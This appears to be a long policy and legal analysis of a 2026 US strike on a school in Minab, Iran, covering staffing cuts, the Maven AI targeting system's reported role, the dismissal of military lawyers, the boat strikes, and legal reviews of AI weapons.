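The unreleased review reportedly identified reduced civilian harm staffing as a contributor to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and reliance on Palantir's system. This account comes from IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's September report. If it is accurate, the finding is significant because the Pentagon would be criticizing a decision by its own leadership.

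The other evidence on staffing is closer to opinion. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press (AP) that the strike was a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Wes Bryant told the AP that the cuts had stopped the Center's work on updating no-strike lists. Neither identified a departed staff member who would have checked this building.

AI's role is the hardest to assess because nobody has publicly explained what Maven did with the Minab compound. Klare reported that Maven helped choose targets and weapons in the campaign. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely.

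Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave a fuller version of that account. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen well in advance. It had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Much of this describes how US targeting usually works, so it is weaker evidence about what happened with this target.

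By September, the review reportedly listed reliance on Maven as a contributing factor. This doesn't necessarily contradict what officials said in March. People created the wrong entry long before the war, but software can make a wrong entry look more reliable than it is. Orenstein suggests that if Maven took in old DIA target codes without verifying them, it may have passed the error on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a building already ranked and matched with a weapon may reasonably assume that someone has checked what it is.

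Computer vision software that compares satellite images from different dates might also have caught the mistake by detecting the new fence. Albergotti reported that human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and usually request such a comparison if they notice anything odd. Under that practice, the software would have run only if someone was already suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison at Minab.

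IBTimes UK's headline goes too far in blaming the AI system, because the article's summary lists reliance on it as one of several contributing factors. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The Pentagon has said very little. Hegseth told *60 Minutes* in March that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". His office referred questions about AI to CENTCOM, which declined to comment.

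### Whether the strike broke the law

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

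Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published by the campaigning outlet Antiwar.com, says the mission found that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". Read with Rona's account, this probably means that US forces aimed at that building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It doesn't mean they knew it was a school.

The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. It therefore had to judge recklessness without a US account of what the people who approved the strike knew. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

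Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Orenstein argues that a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, would need proof of intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined the treaty. Staff who sincerely thought the building was part of a naval base would lack the required intent and knowledge, even if they were grossly negligent. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness led to it.

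Orenstein thinks the strike probably broke the law of war, which a strike can do without being a war crime. The school was not a military objective, so attacking it on its face violated the principle of distinction. The United States makes allowance for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, so the adequacy of the checks is central. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile the duty to take feasible precautions with using years-old data on a fixed building whose new use was visible in commercial satellite images.

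Searching business listings doesn't require a specialist team, so a command with fewer analysts has only a weak argument here that less verification was feasible.

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic route to individual accountability than a war crimes charge. Prosecutors would have to identify a service member who had a duty to update or check the record, knew or should have known about that duty, and culpably failed to perform it, but they would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. The offense applies only to people subject to military law, so it may not cover a civilian analyst at the DIA.

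Legal scholars were still examining the strike in November. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered whether it violated the law of war. They then examined US accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

Iran may also bear some responsibility. The introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. US forces still had to verify what they were attacking, whatever Iran's reason.

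### Whether a full civilian harm team would have caught it

CENTCOM had asked to keep 16 people on its civilian harm team but had only one when the war began. To prevent this strike, a larger team would have had to look at the right block in Minab, recognize the school, and get the target removed in time.

Civilian environment analysts had the best chance of finding the school because they don't have to start with the target file. The school was easy to find in public sources but apparently missing from the records that target developers used. An analyst listing schools near Guard bases on that coast could have found it in an afternoon.

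A red team would probably have been less useful because, as far as is known, nothing in the record made this identification look doubtful. With more than 1,000 targets for the first day, it might have spent its time on buildings that someone had already questioned. It would have found the school only if it had also checked entries that looked sound against newer images or public sources.

Staff updating the no-strike list could also have caught it. But Bryant told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he still worked there. The program had not fixed the list before the cuts, though it might have made progress in the extra year.

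It is uncertain whether the team would have reviewed sites in Minab. Planners had good reason to study the area because the base was a fixed site about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, where the Guard's navy was an obvious concern. Former program staff have said that they would have mapped civilian life in Iran before the war. But CENTCOM's team had spent much of its time on Yemen, and the school's record stayed wrong for as long as the team existed. The team may have examined the building and missed the error, or it may never have had a reason to look.

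Recognizing the school would have been easier than getting it off the target list. An analyst recognized it in 2019, but the analyst's note went into a tool with no link to the target database, and the building stayed on the list. The best argument that a full civilian harm team would have made a difference is that its staff inside CENTCOM could have taken the warning directly to the people building the list.

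Suppose, purely for illustration, that a full team had a 60 percent chance of examining the block, a 95 percent chance of recognizing the school if it did, and a 70 percent chance of then getting the target removed. The chance of preventing the strike would be:

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.40

Nobody knows the real figures, but the uncertainty is mostly about the first and last steps, which depend on how CENTCOM assigned the work and how well its records and staff were connected. Hiring more people helps with the first step, but helps less with the last if their corrections go into another isolated database.

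The remaining staff member could also have found the school, given a few minutes and a reason to look, but the cuts made it less likely that anyone would have both. The cuts probably raised the risk of such a mistake, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they caused this one.

### Whether lawyers or intelligence vetting would have caught it

Military lawyers had less chance of discovering that the building was a school. CENTCOM's target list was subject to their review, and experts told Albergotti that a building identified as a school would have been removed. But Orenstein concludes that a legal review based on the DIA's outdated classification would not have exposed the error. A lawyer reading the file would have seen the building classified as naval, beside other naval buildings.

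A lawyer could still have asked when someone last confirmed the building's use. If the answer had been 2019 or earlier, the lawyer would have had good reason to ask for new images. No public account shows whether a lawyer asked, and no reported finding links the removal of the Judge Advocates General to this strike.

The optional vetting was a more promising safeguard because it is meant to test the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested formal vetting. Even if it did, the reviewers might have relied on the same DIA record.

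Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. The specialists in those jobs develop targets and are separate from the civilian harm staff Hegseth cut. Their shortage began long before 2025.

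The US military has made similar mistakes before. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with the Kunduz hospital strike and the 2021 Kabul strike. Those strikes, like the embassy bombing, happened before the cuts. Bad data would have been a danger at Minab regardless of the number of civilian harm staff, but those staff might have noticed it.

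### What the unreleased findings could settle

Several details that investigators could probably establish would help separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of bad data:

- **Whether anyone had started mapping civilian sites around Minab before CENTCOM's team shrank.** If that work stopped because of the cuts, the case against them would be much stronger. If nobody had planned it, a full team might have missed the school too.
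- **Who reviewed the building, when, and with which images.** A failed review in 2023 or 2024, when civilian harm staff were in place, would suggest that more staff alone were not enough. A check that CENTCOM dropped in 2025 for lack of people would suggest the opposite.
- **Whether CENTCOM requested vetting, and what came back.** If vetting confirmed the wrong label, the main failure was in intelligence. If nobody requested it, commanders skipped a safeguard that the cuts had not removed.
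- **What Maven showed its users.** Logs might reveal whether they could see the age of the DIA entry or any newer images, and how long they spent on the target. Without such evidence, "over-reliance on AI" could mean anything from a misleading display to an officer in a hurry.
- **Why planners spared the clinic nearby.** The New Lines Institute found that the strikes bypassed a newly opened clinic on the same block, and treats this as evidence of how precisely the attackers could choose their targets. If planners had recent information about the clinic, their failure to notice the school is harder to explain. But the clinic may simply never have been on the target list.

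## Whether removing senior lawyers changes legal advice on strikes

No reported finding links the removal of the top military lawyers to the Minab strike, so any evidence that the removal changed legal advice has to come from elsewhere. Because those lawyers did not review targets themselves, the evidence would have to show that their removal affected the lawyers who do, by changing the guidance and training they get, the backing they can expect, or their willingness to object.

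### Who left and who replaced them

Hegseth dismissed two Judge Advocates General on 21 February 2025. Lt. Gen. Joseph Berger had led the Army's lawyers since July 2024, and Lt. Gen. Charles Plummer had led the Air Force's since 2022. Many accounts say he also dismissed the Navy's Judge Advocate General, but Vice Adm. Christopher French had already left that post. French had asked to retire in December 2024 after three months, according to *For first time since 1878, Navy taps Marine as top uniformed lawyer*. His acting replacement, Rear Adm. Lia Reynolds, stayed on, according to Military.com's *'People Are Very Scared'*.

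The confusion is understandable because Hegseth announced he was looking for new top lawyers in all three services, according to JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025), and the administration had reportedly planned to replace French anyway.

Hegseth told Fox News that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The next day he told reporters that he meant "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief", but did not say which orders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports both remarks.

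Berger's known disagreements with the new administration were not about strikes. *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*, by CNN's Bertrand, reports that Berger told the Army's chief of staff he was skeptical about using Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement. Charlie Young, then the Pentagon's acting general counsel, told him to stop meddling in state affairs. In February, Berger's office asked about the legal basis for firing large numbers of probationary employees, and Young refused to discuss it. A right-wing social media account then accused Berger of defying Hegseth's policies on diversity, which the Army denied. Hegseth dismissed him a week later.

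Two of Bertrand's sources said Hegseth's staff interviewed possible successors and asked them about COVID-19 vaccine requirements and transgender troops. Current and former officials called the interviews political litmus tests.

The Army post went to Maj. Gen. Bobby Christine, a National Guard lawyer who took over in July 2025. Bligh, a two-star Marine general, took the Navy post in August and was the first Marine to hold it since 1878. The Air Force took much longer to fill its post. The administration had not nominated anyone when Maj. Gen. Rebecca Vernon, the acting Judge Advocate General, stepped down in October, according to Defense One's *Hegseth fired the Air Force's top lawyer* (2025). The Oklahoma National Guard (2026) announced in February that one of its generals, Christopher Eason, had been confirmed for the job.

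One serving Air Force lawyer had feared that inexperienced people would take over, but Eason, at least, has some experience with military operations. In 2016 he spent several months as the senior lawyer for a special operations air headquarters in the Middle East, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Major General Christopher A. Eason*.

All three posts went to two-star generals, although three-star officers had held them for years. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026) explains why the rank matters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several of the top military lawyers warned against torturing detainees, but as two-star officers they were often too junior to attend the meetings where officials discussed it. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring a third star. It later dropped the requirement, but the services kept the higher rank until 2025.

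Later departures look less like dismissals. Brig. Gen. Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced in July 2026 that he would retire nearly a year early. He said he wanted to put his family first after two years of living apart from his wife (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). Unless contrary evidence emerges, it would be unfair to count his retirement as part of the purge.

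### Changes to the legal corps

In March 2025, Hegseth's personal lawyer, Tim Parlatore, rejoined the Navy as a reserve officer and began coordinating an overhaul of the military's legal system. An official told Bertrand that one early aim was to move uniformed lawyers out of the Pentagon and into the field.

A year later Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless" review of the services' legal offices. In *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), one insider told Defense One that the review was probably a way to shift decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees. But Hegseth's written order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), leaves operational law and the law of armed conflict, which govern strikes, with the Judge Advocates General. They are to issue the deciding opinions on these subjects, in coordination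 with the general counsels. Hegseth also required any changes to preserve their statutory independence, and allowed the services to propose restoring the third star.

The services had six months to carry out the changes. In May 2026, before that deadline, Hegseth created a standing panel under general counsel Earl Matthews to keep reviewing the Pentagon's whole legal system. Its tasks include improving "command advice", according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026). Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, called the new panel a substitute for one that Congress had created and Hegseth had gutted.

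Hegseth justified the March review by complaining that military lawyers were stuck doing civilian work, much of which resulted from his own decisions. In August 2025 he authorized up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges for renewable six-month terms, and the Pentagon lent others to civilian prosecutors' offices.

It is unclear how many lawyers moved. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) puts the number at dozens, while *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) refers to roughly 600. The larger figure matches the number Hegseth authorized, so it may not be a count of those who moved.

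The number of uniformed lawyers has not fallen, at least in the two services that gave Defense One figures. The Air Force had 1,236 judge advocates in late 2025, about nine more than a year before, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from roughly 1,000. The number of their civilian colleagues fell, from about 700 to 550 in the Navy. These losses and the loan of lawyers to the Justice Department leave the remaining lawyers with more work, but none of the figures show how many people left jobs advising on strikes.

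In 2025 the Army made law of war training optional as part of an effort to remove "unnecessary distractions" and concentrate on combat. The Intercept reported that the course covers basic battlefield ethics, prohibited acts and rules of engagement. The course is for soldiers generally, so the change does not make the Army's lawyers less expert, but it could affect their work because they often depend on others to notice and raise legal problems. A soldier who has never learned that a hospital can lose its protection only in narrow circumstances is less likely to call a lawyer about one. It is unclear how many units have dropped the course.

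### Interference or a leader's choice

Federal law explicitly protects these lawyers' independence. Under 10 U.S.C. 7037, no "officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere with" the Army Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the Army's leaders. The statute also bars interference with the independent advice that judge advocates in military units give their commanders. 10 U.S.C. 9037 contains a matching provision for the Air Force.

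Thirteen senators wrote to Hegseth on 3 March 2025 that the firings appeared to violate both statutes (Senator Hirono's office, 2025). They argued that arbitrary dismissals interfere with legal advice because every judge advocate learns that the job depends on loyalty. They also listed autonomous weapons among the subjects on which the military needs independent lawyers.

Others, including some critics of the firings, think leaders may choose their advisers. Dunlap wrote that an administration has a right to leaders who will carry out its policies, so long as the policies are legal. Thomas Ayres, a former deputy Judge Advocate General of the Army, agreed that Hegseth could ask for new nominees. In The Contrarian's *Let's fire all the lawyers*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck thought the firings might comply with the letter of the law, provided the president himself made them, but that they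 violated its spirit.

Hegseth's defenders have the better argument on the text alone, because the statutes protect the giving of advice but set no conditions for removing the lawyer who gives it. West wants Congress to permit removal only for good cause, which would be largely unnecessary if the law already required good cause.

So far, Congress has taken a weaker step in its defense authorization act for 2026, which requires the secretary to notify the armed services committees within five days of removing a Judge Advocate General and to state the reason. A former judge advocate told Defense One (*Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision*, 2025) that the Pentagon might give a generic reason. The services often cite only a "loss of trust and confidence".

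The senators would have a stronger case if they could show that Hegseth fired Berger for particular advice. Young's reported order to stop meddling may be closer to what the statute forbids than the firing was, because the order came in response to advice Berger had given the Army's chief of staff.

### How the effect could reach a strike cell

The lawyer in a strike cell, the team that runs a strike as it happens, belongs to two hierarchies. The operational one runs through the commander and the lawyers at higher headquarters. The administrative one is the lawyer's own service, with the Judge Advocate General at the top. West stresses that the Judge Advocates General work in the administrative hierarchy and do not advise field commanders on combat. This is the best reason to expect the removals to have had little direct effect on strikes.

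The service hierarchy still influences the lawyer's career. Hegseth's March 2026 order requires judge advocates' performance rating system to reflect their legal leaders' control over their work. Depending on how the services apply this, a new Judge Advocate General could gain more influence over lawyers in the field. Hegseth also intervenes in promotions directly, and removed at least 45 officers from promotion lists in 2026, according to a New York Times count cited in Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). The count covers officers of all kinds, so it shows that he is willing to block promotions but not that he has blocked lawyers' promotions over their advice.

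Removing senior lawyers could also change legal advice more slowly, through guidance. If a Judge Advocate General issued an opinion that took a broader view of what counts as a military objective, lawyers throughout the service would probably apply it, and some would approve targets they had once questioned. There is no public evidence that the successors have issued such an opinion.

Support for a lawyer who objects depends only partly on the Judge Advocates General. In the chain of lawyers that Maurer describes, a doubt about an order from above may reach the chairman's legal counsel or the Pentagon's general counsel without going through the service's own Judge Advocate General. For a disputed strike, Widmar's replacement may therefore matter more than Berger's.

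The remaining possibility is that fear changes the advice, and it has the most testimony behind it. Two of the four serving judge advocates who spoke to Bertrand had become more nervous about voicing independent opinions for fear of losing their jobs. An Army lawyer said, "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed." *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push* (Goodman, 2025) reports that an Army Reserve lawyer working as an immigration judge lost that job in December 2025 after granting asylum at a high rate. That case did not involve strikes either, but other lawyers could easily take it as a warning.

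The lawyers who told reporters about their fears are not a random sample of judge advocates, thousands of whom have not spoken to reporters. Another Army lawyer told CNN that top military lawyers had always faced political pressure.

Fear can also make lawyers more cautious about departing from the law. A Navy lawyer not directly involved in the boat strikes said it was unwise to stray far from what the law required, because a later administration might look for evidence of who had. An Air Force lawyer similarly worried that the next administration could fire people for following Trump's guidance. Such lawyers might still give accurate advice, or they might avoid putting anything in writing.

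Lepper thinks some commanders will stop listening to their lawyers because following unwelcome advice could hurt their own careers. If he is right, a commander's willingness to follow such advice matters more than a lawyer's willingness to give it. Gen. Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that he had relied on candid, independent lawyers throughout his career and would continue to do so.

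Different legal advice would not necessarily be worse. Hegseth traces some of his distrust of military lawyers to Iraq in 2005, when, by his account, they told his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he was aiming it at them. Charles Pede, a former Army Judge Advocate General, warned in 2021 that nearly 20 years of restrictive counterterrorism rules had opened a gap between the law of war and stricter policy. A lawyer who mistakes the policy for the law may forbid a lawful strike. But correcting that mistake takes lawyers who know the law well, and it doesn't require dismissing their leaders without a stated reason. David French, a former Army lawyer who complained in 2015 that lawyers had effectively taken combat decisions away from soldiers, wrote after the firings that such dismissals "can degrade the quality of the legal advice that commanders receive".

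### The boat strikes

Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that the administration says carry drugs. The campaign was still under way on 30 November 2026, when a strike killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). Published accounts of the lawyers' part in the strikes mention no role for AI in finding or choosing the boats, so the strikes are evidence about legal advice, not about AI.

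The main legal question is whether the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If it isn't, the law of war provides no basis for killing the crews, and the government would normally have to treat them as criminal suspects. The Justice Department concluded that there is such a conflict and that the president may order the attacks. It had not released its opinion when Bertrand wrote in October 2025, and Defense Department lawyers were already deferring to it.

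Bertrand's sources said international law specialists in the Pentagon general counsel's office had raised concerns. Michael D'Annunzio, the office's top expert on international law, was about to take a job at NATO, and former officials said colleagues had left him out of discussions about the strikes. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, denied that any Pentagon lawyer "with knowledge of these operations" had raised legal concerns. He said lawyers had advised Hegseth and subordinate commanders beforehand that the strikes were permissible.

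Both accounts could be literally true. If officials kept the doubters out of the discussions, the only lawyers "with knowledge" of the operations would be those who had no objection.

Lepper said in May 2026 that serving judge advocates had told him the administration was not asking for their views on the legal opinions behind the boat strikes or the war with Iran. He said they received most of those opinions from above and had to implement them. His account is secondhand, and he is an outspoken critic of the administration, but it is consistent with the deference to the Justice Department. Once that department has declared the campaign lawful, a lawyer at a lower headquarters can still ask whether the opinion covers a particular boat, but has little power to get the opinion reconsidered.

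The most detailed account of a lawyer's advice on a strike comes from the first one, on 2 September 2025, which left two men clinging to an overturned hull for about 45 minutes. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Adm. Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, asked his staff judge advocate whether US forces could lawfully attack again. A lawmaker told Turse that, in a classified briefing, Bradley said the lawyer had deemed a second strike lawful and nobody in the room had objected. Bradley ordered the second strike, and both men died.

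The Pentagon's Law of War Manual describes attacking people left helpless by shipwreck as "dishonorable and inhumane". An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said Bradley had not seen the men's waving as a surrender. But the law protects the shipwrecked as well as those who surrender.

The Former JAGs Working Group, which retired military lawyers founded after the 2025 firings, took a harsher view of the campaign. According to the ABA Journal, the group wrote in one memo that, if the reports were true, giving or carrying out the orders amounted to "war crimes, murder or both".

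A lawyer was present on 2 September, and the commander asked for advice. The lawyer's exact answer is not public, and US Special Operations Command would not discuss it. If the lawyer approved the second strike, the reason may have been sincere agreement, fear, or a sense that the Justice Department's position left little choice. The episode shows that consulting a lawyer is not enough to prevent a strike that many other military lawyers consider plainly illegal, but it doesn't show that the removals six months earlier affected the advice.

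The torture debate of the early 2000s is another reason to doubt that the removals were decisive. The Judge Advocates General were still in their posts then, and several objected, but lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department largely ignored them. An administration can therefore bypass its top military lawyers without firing them. Their objections did leave a record of dissent, which Sen. Lindsey Graham later cited when he argued for raising their rank. A successor who shares the administration's views, or is afraid of the administration, is less likely to leave such a record.

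The boat strikes are fairly good evidence that political leaders can settle a legal question at a level above the lawyers who advise on individual strikes, but much weaker evidence that the firings made those lawyers more compliant.

### Reviewing AI-recommended targets quickly

The boat strikes raise one large legal question that everyone involved knows is controversial, whereas a lawyer who reviews a list of several hundred buildings from Maven has to answer a small question about each, and most of the answers will be routine.

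Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one legal adviser told the researcher Craig Jones he had given input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan. US forces struck that many targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Several lawyers would share such a list and could review much of it in advance, but software that produces targets faster still leaves less time to review each one unless the command adds lawyers.

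Suppose one lawyer has a 12-hour shift to review 300 targets, the number a European general has said such software makes possible each day. That leaves 2.4 minutes per target. If the lawyer asks for newer evidence on 15 of them, and each request takes 20 minutes to resolve, the requests take five hours. The other 285 targets get about a minute and a half each.

Every question therefore has a visible downside for the lawyer and for the commander waiting for the list. Keeping quiet has none that day, and in most cases the target will turn out to match its file. A worried lawyer can ask about five targets instead of 15 without approving anything that looks unlawful, and nobody outside the room would notice. The Minab file would probably have passed such a review.

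Hegseth has said he wants judge advocates beside commanders "where seconds and minutes count". Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, also wants them closer to commanders, provided the services don't cut their numbers. Moving them could help if they could question a target while planners were still building its file, but would help much less if they joined only for the final approval. Bradley's lawyer had up to 45 minutes for a single decision, so more time would not solve the problem on its own.

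Commands could make some of these questions less awkward to ask by making them part of the procedure. If every target folder had to include the date when someone last confirmed the building's use, and an old date automatically triggered a new check, a lawyer would not have to choose between delaying the list and letting through an entry that was seven years old.

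## Legal reviews of AI weapons and software

A judge advocate in a strike cell works with weapons that should already have passed a legal review. Reviewers don't face the time pressure of a strike, so they can address problems that a lawyer can't resolve in two minutes. But the services developed the review procedure for bullets and bombs, and it is poorly suited to software that may change every few weeks.

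### Where the requirement comes from

The best-known source of the duty to review new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Countries that have joined the treaty must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined, and Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary law, which would bind it anyway. Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough make both points in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, and add that other commitments, such as the promise not to use unlawful weapons, imply a responsibility to check new ones.

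American legal reviews of weapons predate the treaty. During the First World War, the office of the Army's Judge Advocate General advised that new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful, according to an account that the Department of Defense (2017) sent to a Swedish research institute. Pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if captured. In 1974, the department issued an instruction requiring legal reviews.

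The requirement for legal review of weapons now comes mainly from two directives. Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Directive 5000.01, the Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), requires an attorney authorized for that purpose to conduct the review. Both were still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, in August 2026. The department had amended 5000.01 in July 2022 and had listed no changes to 2311.01 since 2020.

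Neither directive is a statute, so a defense secretary could rewrite them without Congress's approval. If a secretary dropped the legal reviews, the United States would still be barred from using unlawful weapons, but it would have one less way to identify them.

### How lawyers conduct a review

A review normally starts when the office developing or buying a weapon asks for one. The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) requires acquisition officials to involve lawyers as early as possible, including during research. Officials need a review for a new weapon, a modification of an existing one, and any use that earlier reviews did not reasonably anticipate. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) also covers cyber weapons.

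The review system therefore depends on program staff recognizing that they have a weapon or have modified one. This is easy with a missile, but an engineer who adjusts a model's training data may not think of it as modifying a weapon, in which case no lawyer reviews the change.

There is no single review board. Each service uses its own lawyers:

| Service | Who conducts the review | Variations |
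|---|---|---|
| Army | The National Security Law Division, on behalf of the Judge Advocate General | The Judge Advocate General can designate other offices for particular systems |
| Navy and Marine Corps | The Judge Advocate General of the Navy, according to the department's 2017 account | Another office checks compliance with arms control agreements |
| Air Force | The Operations and International Law Directorate, under authority delegated to its director | The general counsel's office reviews weapons in highly secret programs, and lawyers at major commands may review cyber tools |

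The Navy's entry describes rules from 2011, but the Department of the Navy (2022) has since issued a new acquisition instruction, which still requires legal reviews of weapon systems. Above the services, the Pentagon's general counsel provides guidance on significant legal issues in these reviews and coordinates them, under a Department of Defense directive on that office.

Following the Law of War Manual, the reviewing lawyer asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category, such as blinding lasers. If the weapon passes, the lawyer examines how the service plans to use it and considers whether that use needs restrictions. The lawyer may also recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement to keep the use lawful.

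These questions set a fairly low bar. A weapon is not inherently indiscriminate just because someone can aim it at the wrong building. A Tomahawk would presumably pass all three because it can hit what its operators aim at, yet one probably hit the school in Minab. None of the questions specifies an acceptable error rate, which is often what people most want to know about an AI model.

Lawyers who review a weapon get most of their evidence from the people who want it. Air Force acquisition officials must help reviewers obtain information about the weapon's characteristics and accuracy. In its 2017 account, the Department of Defense describes lawyers as supporting the acquisition process rather than leading it. They will struggle to notice when information is missing, as will a CENTCOM lawyer reviewing a target folder.

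### Extra steps for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds steps for weapons that can select and engage targets on their own once activated. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before the weapon enters service, both in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel.

Three senior officials then verify that the lawyers have done this and decide whether to approve the weapon. Before development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official.

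These officials must also check requirements that the three standard legal questions don't cover. At the development stage, the design must keep attacks within the time and area that the commander intends and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, testers must assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The program also needs a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use, which suits AI better than a one-time opinion does.

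Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that only engage targets an operator has selected and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. These weapons still need an ordinary legal review. War on the Rocks describes the legal part of the senior review as restating a requirement that all weapons have to meet.

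The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate paragraph that makes the services responsible for legal reviews, so on its face a waiver would leave those reviews in place.

### Why AI is harder to review

A bullet wounds in much the same way wherever someone fires it, so a lawyer can examine it once. The errors of a target-recognition model depend on what it is looking at. Suppose a model detects 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of tractors for tanks. In a desert with 100 tanks and 100 tractors, it would report:

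0.95 × 100 = 95 tanks, and 0.01 × 100 = 1 tractor

About one detection in 100 would be wrong. In farmland with ten tanks and 10,000 tractors, the same model would report:

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 tanks, and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 tractors

Now more than 90 percent of its detections are wrong, although the code is the same. A lawyer who saw only the desert results might approve a weapon that would mostly attack farmers. The error rates could also change with the season, the camera or the local style of tractor, which makes the second result even harder to predict from the first.

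The concept of employment therefore matters a great deal in a review of AI. The lawyer can limit the weapon to the kind of place where it was tested, but a commander then has to know about the limit and recognize when the battlefield is no longer that kind of place.

Models also change much faster than most weapons. At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognize them. The weapons would need a software update, perhaps within hours, and then the enemy would try something else. McKee and Colclough see a similar cycle in Ukraine, and think the Army's central review office "cannot possibly keep pace" with it when substantive changes require new reviews.

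The rules also differ on which changes are large enough to require a new review. In the Army, according to the Lieber Institute article, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The U.S. Air Force exempts minor modifications of cyber tools but not of other weapons. Autonomous weapons need a new senior review if certain features differ substantially from what officials approved. None of these tests mentions retraining a model, and all but the Air Force's depend on a judgment of what is substantial.

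### A model retrained after its review

In a hypothetical case, Army lawyers approve a small attack drone with a model that recognizes tanks. The enemy starts covering its tanks with tires, and the model finds only 40 percent of the disguised tanks. Engineers retrain it on a few thousand new images. The retrained model finds 90 percent of them, but it mistakes 4 percent of farm trucks for tanks, up from 1 percent, perhaps because some farm trucks carry tires.

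#### If the model is in a munition

Directive 2311.01 requires a review of modified weapons, so it appears to require a new review of the retrained drone, provided that retraining counts as a modification. It is less clear whether the Army's test requires one. The drone is still meant to attack tanks, so its intended use is the same. Its warhead is also unchanged, so a program manager could argue that its anticipated effects are the same. A lawyer could reply that the effects are very different because the drone will attack four times as many farm trucks.

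The lawyer has the better argument, because the original opinion relied on evidence about accuracy that no longer holds and the change increases the danger to civilians. But the rules don't clearly settle the matter. McKee and Colclough want the Army to consider when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics should require another review.

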